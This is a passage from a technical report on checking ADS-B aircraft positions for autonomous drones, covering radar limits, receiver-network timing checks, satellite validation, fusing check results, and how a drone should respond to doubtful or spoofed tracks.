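The DeTect radar tracked the intruder about 75% of the time on average, with a range of 29% to 100% across encounters. The standard for ground radar is at least 95%. The radar reported only about every three seconds, and processing and transmission typically added more than three seconds of delay. At a closing speed of 180 knots, the helicopter would be about 280 metres closer by the time its position reached the drone.

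The delay also caused split tracks, in which the software treats one aircraft as two or more. In one run, ACAS Xr tracked the intruder by ADS-B while also showing five radar tracks of it at wrong distances and altitudes. A spoofing check would see this as a disagreement between radar and broadcast, even though both came from the same aircraft and the broadcast was genuine.

The Vantis radar was faster, with an average delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and generally more accurate. But its continuity on radar alone ranged from 34% to 100%, and only six of 34 runs reached 95%.

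Sagetech Avionics found the EchoFlight radar's tracks "typically not useful" for surveillance or for resolving threats. The radar usually detected an intruder once it was ahead of the drone and within a mile, but often showed it as several tracks among many false ones. Results improved over the three days as the testers tuned the radar and flew higher, away from ground clutter, and as wildfire smoke thinned. Even so, the radar's altitude readings for an intruder in level flight varied by about 2,000 feet. Detection at one mile also leaves the drone too little time to complete its manoeuvre at a closing speed of 180 knots.

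NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) describes 2019 flights in which a small prototype airborne radar from Honeywell could not hold stable tracks of intruder aircraft.

Sagetech Avionics concluded that the radars, despite failing to meet the continuity requirement, usually gave ACAS Xr enough data to produce meaningful traffic information and advisories without ADS-B. This finding is useful for avoiding aircraft that do not broadcast, but it is weaker evidence that radar can catch false broadcasts, because the company reports no runs with false ADS-B positions. The company also evaluated only tracks of the planned intruders, so it did not calculate how often the radars produced false tracks. An engineer would need that rate to know how often a ghost aircraft might match a false radar track by chance.

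### When two sources share the same data

ACAS Xr expects radar tracks to include an altitude, but the DeTect radar did not measure one. The team's software matched each radar track to an ADS-B report and copied the report's altitude into the track. If a helicopter broadcasts an altitude 1,000 feet too high, the radar track has the same error, so the two altitudes agree. The radar is therefore an independent check on the broadcast horizontal position but not on the altitude.

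The copied altitude probably affected the radar-only runs too. In the DeTect tests, the testers blocked ADS-B at the input to ACAS Xr but left the intruder's transmitter on, so the ground software could still have copied the altitude it broadcast. The software could not have done this with an aircraft that broadcasts nothing.

Whenever the Vantis network had ADS-B data for an aircraft, it sent that data in place of the radar track, in the same message format, so the testers had to turn off the intruder's transponder to get any radar tracks. If the network's receivers picked up a ghost aircraft, the drone could receive the ghost once directly and once through a feed it treats as radar.

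ACAS Xr can use a ground-radar feed to validate ADS-B. Reliable Robotics says that in the California flights, the system selected this feed as its source when radar data was available to validate the track. If the feed contains relayed ADS-B, the system may validate a broadcast against a copy of the same broadcast.

The cost can be put into numbers. Suppose 1% of tracks are ghosts. An independent radar matches 75% of real aircraft, and by chance also matches 1% of ghosts. After a match, the probability that a track is a ghost is

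0.01 × 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.75),

or about 0.013%. If the "radar" track is a copy of the broadcast, every ghost matches and so does every real aircraft, so the probability remains 1%.

Sources can share data in less obvious ways. ACAS Xr expected a radar report every second, so the North Dakota team repeated each DeTect report to fill the gaps. A tracker that treats three copies of a report as separate measurements will underestimate its error. Averaging three measurements with independent errors divides the random error by √3, but averaging three copies does not reduce it. The team also had to construct the error covariances for the DeTect tracks. The matching test scales every difference by these covariances, so it is unreliable if they are wrong.

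In California, the radar's manufacturer gave Reliable Robotics only the tracks that ADS-B had confirmed. The published figures may therefore overstate the radar's accuracy, because they exclude any radar track too far off to match its ADS-B track. With only confirmed tracks, Reliable Robotics also could not tell whether a gap came from the radar or from ADS-B.

An engineer should trace each value in a track back to the instrument that measured it, and use only independently measured values for validation. A combined feed can still help the drone follow traffic, but each report must be labeled with its true source.

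### When the sensor detects nothing

If a broadcast shows a helicopter three miles ahead and the radar detects nothing there, the track may be a ghost or the radar may have missed a real aircraft. Suppose again that 1% of tracks are ghosts, and that each look detects a real aircraft with a probability of 75%. If the looks are independent, the radar misses a real aircraft three times in a row with a probability of 0.25³, or 1.6%. Ignoring false detections, it always misses a ghost. After three misses, the probability that the track is a ghost is

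0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25³) ≈ 39%.

So the helicopter is still more likely to be real than fake. Seven misses would raise the probability that it is fake above 99%. But with one look every three seconds and a three-second delay, that would take about 21 seconds, and the drone could wait only 17 seconds.

In practice, radar misses are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the helicopter is somewhere the radar cannot detect it, for example behind a hill. The probability of missing a real aircraft three times is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or 21%, and the probability of a ghost rises only to 4.5%. It stays below 5% however many times the radar misses, because the radar would also miss a hidden helicopter every time.

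Radar performance also varied a lot between encounters. The 75% matches the DeTect radar's average continuity, which fell to 29% in the worst encounter. If the radar has only a 29% chance of detecting a real aircraft on each look, three misses raise the probability of a ghost from 1% to only 2.7%.

A drone that turns away from another aircraft can put it outside its radar's field of view. After the Honeywell radar failed to hold tracks in 2019, NASA simulated a better one by hiding ADS-B tracks that lay outside a set field of view. In the flights that studied remote pilots, this field extended 2.5 nautical miles, 110 degrees to either side and 15 degrees up and down. The intruder left it in 26 of 27 avoidance manoeuvres, and 59% of intruders were outside it at their closest approach. The pilots lost the traffic information for at least 13 seconds, and in one case for 87 seconds. Against fast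 intruders, they turned by 128 degrees on average, which is enough to put an aircraft that was ahead outside the 110-degree limit.

The software should therefore count a miss as evidence only if the reported position is inside the sensor's field of view, with a clear line of sight. It should also use a detection rate measured for a similar type of aircraft at a similar distance and height. In the examples above, this would reduce but not remove the 20% chance of a blind spot.

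A radar's actual detection rate can fall far below the expected rate, as a test in California showed. Reliable Robotics flew a small drone about six miles from the Skyler radar, at first with a reflector that should have made it as visible to radar as a Cessna 172. The company expected the radar to track the drone at that distance, but it never did, with or without the reflector. Software that assumed a 75% chance of detection on every look would soon have marked this real drone as nonexistent.

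### False detections in the radar itself

*Ontology-Based Anomaly Detection for Air Traffic Control Systems* assumes that attackers cannot falsify primary radar. This assumption is too strong, since Ghazanfari and colleagues list false echoes as a threat to radar, and printed patterns that hide aircraft as a threat to cameras. An attacker who can fool both the radar and the ADS-B receiver could make a ghost aircraft pass a check that compares their data.

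*SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025) is a benchmark for how trackers respond to false radar detections. Le and Le name a real dataset, recorded with a Skyler radar at Hampton University, as its basis, but the experiments they describe use simulated radar measurements of three moving objects and one stationary object. They added the false detections in software, without transmitting false radar signals, and did not test false ADS-B messages.

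Besides drift and ghost attacks, the benchmark has a mirror attack, which reflects the true position across a line. Le and Le compared two ways of assigning detections to tracks. A nearest-neighbour tracker uses the closest detection, and a probabilistic tracker takes a weighted average of all the plausible ones. If a true and a false detection 100 metres apart seem equally likely, the probabilistic tracker puts the aircraft halfway between them, 50 metres off, while the nearest-neighbour tracker is either right or 100 metres off.

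| Attack | Error with nearest neighbour | Error with probabilistic tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.1 m | 66.1 m |
| Ghost | 66.3 m | 77.1 m |
| Mirror | 72.1 m | 75.4 m |

The probabilistic tracker did better against drift and worse against ghosts, which fits how it works, because extra detections pull its average away from the truth. But the differences are at most 11 metres, and Le and Le do not report how much the results vary between runs. They also do not report the trackers' errors without an attack, so it is unclear how much of each error the attack caused. Their overall average of 76.2 metres is higher than the average for either tracker, which is impossible if it covers the same six results, whose average is 72.3 metres.

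Le and Le also use the abbreviation GNN for both the nearest-neighbour method and a graph neural network that learns the assignments, so it is not entirely clear which one produced the first column. The three attacks are still useful test cases. An engineer could add them to recorded radar data and run each tracker with and without the attack. Including matching ADS-B tracks would test whether false radar detections can make a ghost aircraft pass validation.

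## Checking positions with networks of ground and satellite receivers

When several ground receivers time the same ADS-B message, the differences in arrival time depend on where the transmitter is, regardless of the position the message reports. A network of receivers can therefore check the reported position without radar and without querying the aircraft. The main drawback is that the check happens on the ground, so the autonomous aircraft needs a data link to get the result.

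### Refuting a position with two receivers

Suppose receiver A stands at (0, 0) and receiver B at (40, 0), measured in kilometres, and a message reports a helicopter at (10, 20). The reported position is

√(10² + 20²) = 22.4 km from A and √(30² + 20²) = 36.1 km from B.

At the speed of light, the 13.7 km difference means the message should reach A 46 microseconds before B. If the transmitter is really at (35, 5), it is 35.4 km from A and 7.1 km from B, so the message reaches A 94 microseconds after B. The residual is 140 microseconds. Baege, Schaller and colleagues used receivers precise to about 0.05 microseconds in *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*. With that precision, a single message is enough to show that the position is false.

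A match proves much less, because every point that is 13.7 km closer to A than to B gives the same 46-microsecond difference in arrival time. These points form a hyperbola that crosses the line between the receivers at about (13.2, 0). A transmitter there would pass the test although it is 20 km from the reported position.

The same geometry limits the detection of small errors. If the helicopter's reported position is 300 metres too far east, the expected time difference changes by 1.3 microseconds. If it is 300 metres off along the hyperbola, slightly west of north, the difference changes by about a nanosecond, which no receiver in these studies could measure. A third receiver at (0, 40) would help, because this second error changes the time difference between that receiver and A by 1.7 microseconds.

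Altitude is harder to check. If the helicopter flies at 1,000 feet but reports 2,000, the expected difference in arrival time between receivers A and B changes by only 8 nanoseconds. Active interrogation could not verify altitude either, for a similar reason.

The calculation so far assumes that the two clocks agree, but volunteers' receivers often have no common clock. Baege and colleagues therefore test how much the residual varies along a track, not its average size. A constant clock offset adds the same amount to every residual, so it does not affect their variance. Suppose a fixed transmitter at (35, 5) broadcasts a false helicopter flying east from (10, 20) at 180 knots. The measured time difference stays constant, while the expected one changes by 0.4 microseconds per second. After five seconds the residual has changed by 2 microseconds, which precise receivers can easily detect.

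This version of the test would miss a ghost aircraft that appears to approach A from the west along the line through both receivers. A real aircraft on that path is always 40 km closer to A than to B, so its time difference stays constant, as a fixed transmitter's does.

### Why locating a transmitter takes four receivers

Multilateration locates a transmitter by comparing the times at which its signal reaches different receivers. Each receiver supplies one arrival time, so it normally takes four to find the transmitter's three coordinates and the moment of transmission, which ADS-B messages do not include. Subtracting one arrival time from the other three removes the moment of transmission and leaves three time differences. Each defines a curved surface, and the surfaces meet at the transmitter. Three receivers are enough if the altitude is known from another source. A broadcast already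 supplies all three coordinates, so the time difference between two receivers can be enough to show that the broadcast position is false.

Multilateration also needs receivers that are well spread out around the aircraft. Engineers describe this geometry with the dilution of precision, a factor that multiplies the measurement error. A timing error of 0.1 microseconds is equivalent to 30 metres, so a factor of 10 makes it a position error of 300 metres. In *Lightweight Location Verification in Air Traffic Surveillance Networks*, Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic rate a factor below 6 as good and one above 20 as poor. The factor for altitude is often especially high because ground receivers are all at roughly the same height.

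Experiments by Strohmeier and colleagues show that it is much easier to refute a reported position than to find the true one. To locate aircraft, they divided the sky into 150-metre squares, calculated the expected time differences for each, and averaged the positions of the five squares that best matched the measurements. The average error was 122 metres with five receivers, 312 metres with three, and 27 kilometres with two. Yet two receivers were enough to expose more than 90% of the simulated false transmitters on the ground.

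The software compares the residuals from a series of messages with those from genuine flights, using a rank test that does not assume the errors follow a bell curve. With two receivers, the test caught 94% of fixed ground transmitters after 10 messages. It also caught 74% of aircraft that had secretly turned 10 to 45 degrees off their reported course, rising to 90% after 100 messages. The test flagged fewer than 0.1% of 10,443 genuine flights after 10 messages and none after 30.

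The simulated ground transmitters were easy to detect because they were about 78 km from the positions they reported. The diverted aircraft were 7 km from their reported positions on average, which is still more than 20 times the 300 metres in the example requirement.

Strohmeier and colleagues recommend using about 50 messages to catch diverted aircraft and estimate that collecting them takes less than 10 seconds, or 20 if half the messages are lost. The estimate seems to count messages of every type. Aircraft send their position only twice a second, so collecting 50 position messages would take 25 seconds without losses and 50 seconds with half of them lost, both more than the 17 seconds the drone can spare.

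### How much coverage the second receiver adds

Strohmeier and colleagues report that checking positions with two receivers covers more than 100 times the area that multilateration does. They analysed 53.6 million messages that eight receivers collected from aircraft at cruising altitude.

| Receivers that heard the message | Share of messages | Share of the covered area |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | 40.0% | 45.8% |
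| At least three | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| At least four | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Enough for multilateration, with a dilution factor below 10 | 0.36% | 0.37% |

The hundredfold gain comes from comparing the top row with the bottom row. The area covered by two receivers is only nine times the area covered by four, so most of the gain is due to requiring good geometry for multilateration. Two receivers can also have bad geometry, as the 300-metre error along the hyperbola showed, so the comparison overstates the advantage of the two-receiver test.

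The gain also depends on the network's density. Darabseh, AlKhzaimi and Pöpper (2020), in *MAVPro*, examined five minutes of worldwide data from the OpenSky Network, which collects aircraft broadcasts from volunteers' receivers for research. Of the messages, 44% reached at least four receivers, 25% reached two or three, and 31% reached only one. In that network, requiring two receivers instead of four raised the share of messages that could be checked from 44% to 69%, a factor of 1.6.

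### How small an error a network can detect

Landzaat, Driessen and van Hintum tested a two-receiver check on data from a multilateration system that Dutch air traffic control operates over the North Sea. Their paper, *TDOA based ADS-B validation using a Particle Filter and Statistical Hypothesis testing*, describes a particle filter that represents the aircraft by 50,000 possible positions and velocities. The filter places these candidates along the hyperbola from the first measurement, moves them forward in time, and keeps mainly those that agree with later measurements. The software then compares the reported position with the remaining candidates.

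Landzaat and colleagues conclude that the check can tell a real position from a false one when they are roughly 750 to 1,000 metres apart. Their detailed results for one airliner are less favourable. They shifted its reported track by a fixed amount and counted how many messages still passed. With the strictest of their three thresholds, the results were:

| Shift in the reported position | Messages accepted after a horizontal shift | Messages accepted after a vertical shift |
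|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 99.9% | 58% |
| 750 m | 98.8% | 30% |
| 1,000 m | 87% | 17% |
| 1,250 m | 34% | 10% |
| 1,500 m | 3% | 5% |

The range of 750 to 1,000 metres fits the vertical errors fairly well. For horizontal errors, the filter rejected most messages only once the error reached 1,250 to 1,500 metres. These rejection rates cover the whole flight, including the early minutes when the cloud was still too wide for the filter to reject anything. The filter may therefore eventually detect smaller errors, but that would be of little use to a drone with 17 seconds to spare.

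Landzaat and colleagues also tracked a helicopter at about 2,500 feet, which is closer to what a drone would meet. The filter estimated the helicopter's horizontal position correctly but not its height, and the strictest threshold rejected 4.7% of its genuine messages, or about 340 an hour at two position messages a second. They had designed that threshold for a false alarm rate of one in a million, assuming that the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty was accurate. For the helicopter's height, it evidently was not.

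### Telling a deceived aircraft from a false transmitter

A network can also help identify why a position is false. In *ADS-B Crowd-Sensor Network and Two-Step Kalman Filter*, Leonardi and Sirbu (2021) ran two tests on every message. The track test, which a lone drone could also run, compares the reported position with the one a Kalman filter predicts. The timing test compares the measured time differences with those that the track implies. Leonardi and Sirbu added simulated attacks to an hour of OpenSky data from five receivers around Lisbon, which contained 264,799 position messages from 163 aircraft.

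When the reported position suddenly jumped by 400 metres, as it might when GNSS spoofing begins, the track test caught more than 95% of the jumps. The timing test added nothing, because the timing errors in this network were equivalent to about 150 metres and hid such a small change. When a fixed ground transmitter broadcast false messages describing a smooth, realistic flight, the track test caught at most 10% of them and the timing test caught more than 98%.

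A jump that fails only the track test therefore suggests a spoofed GNSS receiver, and a smooth track that fails only the timing test suggests a false transmitter. But a GNSS position that drifts away slowly can pass the track test and later fail the timing test, so it looks like a false transmitter. Leonardi and Sirbu also suggest checking the surrounding traffic. A GNSS spoofer affects all the aircraft near it and may give them all the same false position, while someone broadcasting false ADS-B messages can place ghost aircraft anywhere. This check helps around a busy airport, but a helicopter at low altitude may have no other aircraft nearby for comparison.

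With both tests running, about 4 in 10,000 genuine messages raised a false alarm. For the drone's 10 tracks, that is 29 false alarms an hour.

### Checking who heard the message

Some networks cannot time messages accurately but still record which receivers picked up each one. In *Trust the Crowd*, Jansen, Niu and colleagues used only this record to check reported positions. They divided Europe into squares of about 10 km and used a day of OpenSky data, with 133 million messages and 729 receivers, to learn which receivers usually pick up an aircraft in each square. A false transmitter on the ground tends to reach a different set of receivers than an aircraft at the reported position would. If a message reports an aircraft above 10 receivers and only one of them picks it up, either the other nine missed it or the aircraft is somewhere else.

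Volunteers can join such a network freely, so an attacker could add receivers that report messages nobody transmitted. The check can still work if at least three genuine receivers cover the area, because they will not have received the false messages. Three or more receivers covered 63% of Europe. The method also depends on keeping receiver locations secret. Jansen and colleagues accept that it would fail against an attacker who knew them and could reproduce a normal reception pattern.

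The check detected simulated false transmitters almost at once, but it was slow to detect GNSS spoofing of an aircraft. When spoofing made the reported course differ from the true one by 5 degrees, the check detected 96% to 97% of cases, with a median delay of 15 to 17 minutes. In 15 minutes, an airliner flying at 900 km/h would end up about 20 km from its reported position. When the courses differed by 45 degrees, the median delay was still 6 to 9 minutes.

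Jansen and colleagues report no false alarms, but they set the threshold at the lowest score that any of their 1,000 genuine test tracks had produced. None of those tracks could have raised an alarm, so the result is weak evidence of the false alarm rate on new traffic.

The same kind of record has worked less well for locating aircraft. In *Securing the Sky*, Darabseh, Khandker and Pöpper estimated positions from the area where the receivers' coverage overlaps and concluded that the estimates were not yet accurate enough for security checks.

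### Eight months of real traffic

In most of these studies, researchers added simulated attacks to recorded traffic that they assumed to be genuine. Baege and colleagues also searched the recordings themselves for false positions, applying their variance test to OpenSky data from Central Europe between July 2022 and February 2023. The data totaled 83 terabytes, with more than two billion records a day. They found no clear evidence of widespread malicious spoofing.

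Many of the anomalies came from the receivers, whose most common fault was an imprecise clock. Other receivers had the wrong location on record, which made the expected time differences wrong for every aircraft whose signals they received. Baege and colleagues identified these faults by comparing receiver pairs. If only the pairs that include one receiver look wrong, that receiver is probably at fault. If nearly all the pairs look wrong for one aircraft, the problem is in that aircraft's broadcasts.

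One aircraft sent correct positions only occasionally. Its equipment was probably defective, because the errors, though they resembled GPS jamming, continued for a long time and over a wide area. Other aircraft sent nearly unchanging positions for short periods. Baege and colleagues could not find the cause and did not rule out GNSS spoofing.

In another case, two aircraft were flying over Central Europe under the same 24-bit address, and the data seemed to show extra aircraft on different paths. ADS-B saves space by encoding positions in two alternating message formats, and software combines one message of each kind to calculate the aircraft's position. If the two messages come from different aircraft, the result is a position where neither of them is, so extra aircraft can appear in the data without anyone transmitting anything false.

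The absence of attacks is good news about that period, but it is weak evidence about the present. According to PNT Labs, spoofing began to affect civil aviation on a wide scale in late 2023, months after the data ends. The test would also have missed many attacks. Baege and colleagues altered 1% of the flights from February 2023 to see how many it would catch:

| | Fixed transmitter, invented flight | GNSS spoofing, hidden 20-degree turn |
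|---|---|---|
| Altered flights | 1,964 | 1,116 |
| Flights with enough data to test | 1,763 | 1,072 |
| Detected, of those tested | 81% | 48% |
| Unaltered flights flagged | 0.08% | about 0.01% |

The test caught 73% of the invented flights when the count included flights that too few receivers heard. The rate rose to 97% for tracks with more than 1,000 messages, but an aircraft sending two position messages a second takes more than eight minutes to send that many. Some of the "unaltered" flights that the test flagged had real faults, so the actual false alarm rate was probably lower than the one in the table.

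Hidden turns were harder to detect because they change the time differences less. They also produce errors much like those from a receiver whose location is recorded incorrectly. To cover a large area, Baege and colleagues had to accept mediocre receivers and loose thresholds. They suggest giving each pair of receivers its own threshold, so that a precise pair could catch smaller errors.

The software processed an hour of traffic in about five minutes, fast enough to keep up. But it worked in one-hour batches, and a drone would need a version that updates its result every few seconds.

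### Checking positions from orbit

Aireon, which has ADS-B receivers on the 66 satellites of the Iridium network, sells a similar check worldwide. When several satellites receive the same message, the company calculates the aircraft's track from the arrival times and the Doppler shift (the change in frequency caused by relative motion). It then compares this track with the broadcast positions and attaches a pass or fail flag. PNT Labs' description relies on Aireon's own data, so it is close to a vendor's account.

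In July 2025, the check flagged an aircraft over Myanmar whose reported position moved more than 3,000 miles, into Australian-managed airspace, during about four minutes of interference. Near Townsville in 2024, it flagged two false positions that lasted only 15 and 30 seconds. PNT Labs selected these cases as examples and gives no rate for missed detections or false alarms.

The check fails a reported position that is more than about three nautical miles from the calculated one. The drone and the helicopter in the running example are that far apart, so the helicopter could be right next to the drone and its reported position would still pass. The threshold may vary, though. Aireon's check also flagged the aircraft at Lima whose position had shifted to a parallel runway, which would normally be much less than three miles away. PNT Labs does not explain the difference.

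Satellite checks are well suited to oceans and remote regions, where ground receivers are scarce. For a drone, their most practical use may be to warn that GNSS spoofing is affecting aircraft in the area.

### False signals that pass at several receivers

An attacker who controls when a false message reaches each receiver can make the time differences match a false position. Researchers had already shown this in laboratories. In *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration*, Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues (2025) reported the first documented successful attack on commercial multilateration equipment. They installed two commercial systems of types already in operational use, with nine ground stations at five sites, and kept their test signals inside shielded boxes.

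The laboratory method failed against both systems, but after further work Senn and colleagues made both display false aircraft. They say this takes "considerably greater effort" than spoofing ADS-B alone. Both manufacturers acknowledged the problem. Fixing it will take time because it comes from multilateration itself rather than a flaw in either product.

Agreement among several receivers is therefore strong evidence but not proof. Strohmeier and colleagues note that every additional receiver makes a coordinated attack harder. Baege and colleagues describe another defence, comparing physical features of the signal at different receivers, since messages from separate transmitters may differ in ways that one aircraft's signal would not.

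### Getting the result to the aircraft

The ground system has to send its result in a form the drone can interpret. EUROCONTROL (2025) publishes a standard format that ground stations use to pass on ADS-B reports. In this format, a station sets one bit to 1 if an independent position check found a discrepancy, and to 0 if the position passed or the station has no such check. A drone that reads 0 as "valid" would accept every position from a station that never checks any. It needs separate data on whether a check took place, when, and with how many receivers. The station and the drone also need compatible software, because the current edition of the format does not work with edition 2.1 or earlier.

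The trade publication Unmanned Systems Technology reports that the avionics company uAvionix offers a commercial service that scores each track by comparing timing, Doppler shift and motion at a network of low-cost receivers. The service sends drone operators the score with each position update. This description comes from the company and includes no error rates. The same article quotes a 2017 FAA white paper, under which drones may "only maneuver automatically against ADS-B tracks that have been validated". A ground network could provide that validation for drones too small to carry an interrogator.

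The data link need not add much delay, since the ground-radar link in the California flights took 0.4 seconds. Collecting enough messages takes far longer, but the network can start before the helicopter comes near the drone. If the network has followed the helicopter for several minutes, a result may be ready when the drone first needs one. The 17-second limit matters most for tracks that have just appeared and for aircraft whose reported positions have just become false.

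An old validation result from the network can mislead the drone. If the network validated a helicopter's position 30 seconds ago and GNSS spoofing began 10 seconds ago, the drone would still treat the position as good. Each result therefore needs a time stamp and a short lifetime. If the drone's link to the network fails, it should treat its tracks as unchecked once their results expire. The link also needs authentication, or an attacker could send false results along with the false positions.

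Sending the drone a result that identifies the aircraft only by its address is also risky. An attacker near the drone could transmit under the address of a real helicopter. The ground receivers may receive only the real helicopter's messages and correctly validate them, while the drone receives the false messages and treats them as validated. If the ground system also sends the position it checked, the drone can compare that position with the one it received.

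### Why low-flying traffic often lacks coverage

ADS-B signals travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far away a receiver can hear an aircraft. Over smooth ground, the distance in kilometres is approximately

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A receiver on a 10-metre mast can hear an airliner at 11,600 metres from about 460 km away, but a helicopter at 120 metres from only 58 km. Its coverage area is about 60 times smaller at the lower height, before allowing for hills and buildings. The coverage figures from Strohmeier and colleagues apply to cruising altitude and would be much worse where small drones fly.

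In an example from uAvionix, a display marks an aircraft leaving Denver airport red when only one receiver picks up its signal, yellow when two do and green when three do. The fewest receivers are available to check the aircraft's position while it is low, which is when a small drone is most likely to meet it.

False transmitters near the ground are even harder for the network to detect. A transmitter with its antenna two metres up can reach a receiver on a 10-metre mast from about 19 km away, but it can reach a drone at 120 metres from about 51 km. The drone may therefore receive signals from a ghost aircraft that no ground receiver detects. In the earlier example, the transmitter at (35, 5) is 7 km from B and 35 km from A. If it stood on flat ground, A would not receive its signal and there would be no time difference to measure. Baege and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations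 by assuming a transmitter high enough to reach many receivers.

Even so, A's failure to receive a signal is useful evidence if A normally receives signals from helicopters at the reported position. Jansen and colleagues use this kind of evidence, but it requires knowing A's real coverage at low altitude, where hills and buildings can block signals. Recorded airliner traffic reveals little about that coverage. An operator with regular delivery routes could measure it by flying a helicopter or drone with a transmitter along them, then add receivers where fewer than three pick up the signal.

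Extra receivers do not help detect aircraft that transmit nothing, and the traffic broadcast from ground stations does not always include these aircraft. According to the FAA's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*, near wind farms, aircraft with neither a transponder nor ADS-B may not appear on radar and will not appear in that broadcast.

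## Deciding what the aircraft does when a check fails

A drone with several checks will often get conflicting results. For example, a helicopter's reported position may agree with the measured distance while the radar detects nothing there. The software has to combine these results into one estimate of how far to trust the track, then choose a response that does little harm if the estimate is wrong.

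### Combining several verdicts

The simplest rules count passes. The software can accept a track if any check passes it, only if all do, or if a majority do. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys a fourth rule, which gives more weight to more reliable checks by adding log-likelihood ratios. Let m be the probability that a check passes a false track, and f the probability that it fails a real one. A pass adds ln((1 − f)/m) to the track's score. A failure adds ln(f/(1 − m)), which is negative for any useful check. The software accepts the track if the total is above a threshold.

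Suppose the drone has a radar that passes 1% of false tracks and fails 2% of real ones, which is better than any radar in the North Dakota flights. It also has a distance check and a ground timing check, each of which passes 30% of false tracks and fails 10% of real ones. A radar pass adds 4.6 to the score and a radar failure subtracts 3.9. For each of the other two checks, a pass adds 1.1 and a failure subtracts 1.9. If all errors are independent, the rules compare as follows:

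| The software accepts a track if | False tracks accepted | Real tracks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Any check passes | 51% | 0.02% |
| All three pass | 0.09% | 21% |
| At least two pass | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| The score is above 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| The score is above −2 | 9.9% | 0.4% |

With a threshold of 0, the software accepts a track only when the radar detects it, because the two weaker checks together cannot outweigh the radar. With a threshold of −2, the software also accepts a track that the radar missed if both other checks passed it. This threshold lets through about as many false tracks as the majority vote but rejects less than a third as many real ones.

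A check that could not run should add nothing to the score. Radar, for instance, cannot check the position of a helicopter behind a hill. The software should also use the size of a residual where it can, because a pass-or-fail result treats residuals of 345 metres and 3 kilometres as the same failure.

The score is correct only if the checks err independently and the engineer knows their error rates. In this example, the radar and distance checks both rely on the drone's own position. Suppose that position is badly wrong 1% of the time, and every track then fails both checks. When a track fails both but passes the timing check, the score makes that result 115 times more likely for a false track than for a real one, but the correct figure is 19. With the threshold at −2, the software would reject 1.4% of real tracks instead of 0.4%.

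*Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) reviews methods that can correct for shared causes, but engineers using them must know in advance how often the checks fail together. Engineers can estimate this rate from flight data for genuine aircraft, but for false tracks it depends on the attacker, who may be able to fool two checks with one technique. It is safer to count two checks with a known common weakness as one, and to test the drone's own position separately.

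### What each mistake costs

Suppose that hitting a real aircraft is 10,000 times as harmful as dodging a fake one, and that the drone will hit the helicopter if the helicopter is real and the drone ignores its track. If p is the probability that the helicopter is real, and a dodge counts as 1 unit of harm, then ignoring the track causes 10,000p units on average. Ignoring the track is therefore better than dodging only if p is below 1 in 10,000.

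The three checks in the example cannot provide that much certainty. A false track is about 2,400 times more likely than a real one to fail all three. If 1% of tracks are false, a track that fails all three still has a 3.9% chance of being real, nearly 400 times the limit. Even if half of all tracks were false, the chance would be 0.04%, four times the limit. On these figures, the drone should avoid a nearby track even if it fails all three checks.

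The limit rises if a collision is less certain. If ignoring a real helicopter would lead to a collision only one time in ten, discarding is the better choice when p is below 1 in 1,000. The limit also rises if dodging is dangerous. If one manoeuvre in 1,000 ends in a collision with something else, such as a building or another drone, the average loss from dodging is 11 instead of 1, and discarding is the better choice when p is below about 1 in 900.

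### How an attacker could exploit each policy

A drone that dodges every ghost gives an attacker some control over where it flies. In the simulations described earlier, false advisories moved airliners by an average of 590 feet. The cost calculation also treats each ghost as a separate event, but an attacker can send another as soon as the drone dodges the last. Ten thousand dodges cost as much as one collision, and one of them may eventually take the drone into other traffic.

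An engineer can reduce this risk by planning dodges only through airspace known to be clear of obstacles, and by limiting how far unvalidated tracks can divert the drone from its route. Some of those tracks will be real aircraft, so the limit could keep the drone from avoiding one. When the drone reaches the limit, landing may be better than dodging again or flying on.

An attacker can also exploit a strict filter to hide a real aircraft from the drone. Suppose the attacker transmits false positions under a real helicopter's address, and the checks correctly detect that they contradict the helicopter's own reports. If the software responds by blocking the address, it discards the true reports along with the false ones, and the drone no longer avoids the helicopter. The attack works only if the checks detect the false reports. Two aircraft that share an address by mistake could cause the same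 failure.

When a check fails, the software should reject the reported position rather than the aircraft. It can keep one track for each plausible position and avoid all of them until a measurement rules some out. If a helicopter answers a query but its reported position is wrong, the drone should discard the position and keep a record that something is flying at the measured distance. Any block on an address should expire within seconds.

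### Responses between trusting and discarding

With a minute left before the aircraft would meet, the drone can start with responses that barely disrupt its flight, such as querying the transponder again. This takes about a second and may clear up a chance failure. It does not help much if the position error is sideways, because the measured distance will match again.

The drone can also keep the track but widen its uncertainty. If a reported position fails a check by 400 metres, the tracker can raise the assumed error from 30 metres to 400, so that the avoidance logic considers a larger area. But a system like ACAS X, which averages over possible positions, may then choose a weaker advisory, because spreading the positions out leaves fewer of them on a collision course. An engineer should test for this, and may need to make the logic respond to the most dangerous plausible position instead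 of the average.

If radar or active interrogation is also tracking the helicopter, the software can switch to that source. The avoidance logic has to switch too. This did not always happen in the 2025 flights, and rejected positions stayed selected. If there is no other source, the software should keep the track and mark it as doubtful.

While it is uncertain whether a track is real, an early, gentle manoeuvre is often the best response. Moving sideways at 5 metres per second for 60 seconds gives 300 metres of separation. If the drone waits until 15 seconds remain, it has to move at 20 metres per second to get the same separation. If the track turns out to be false, the early manoeuvre has only added a short detour. Moving may also help a distance check expose a false position. The drone has to choose a direction that does not take it towards any of the other aircraft's plausible positions.

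A remote supervisor may have sources of information the drone lacks, such as a ground radar display or a radio link to a controller. But the supervisor needs several seconds to react, and the drone should not wait for an answer before it starts to move. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a planner may lack the time to work out a new safe path after it detects a failure. The drone therefore needs an action planned in advance in case nobody replies.

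Ghazanfari and colleagues list "hold-on-mismatch" among the defences against forged air traffic control instructions. Holding is a reasonable response to a doubtful instruction, but it is less safe when the traffic data is doubtful, because a drone that hovers while it waits for better data may be in the path of a real helicopter.

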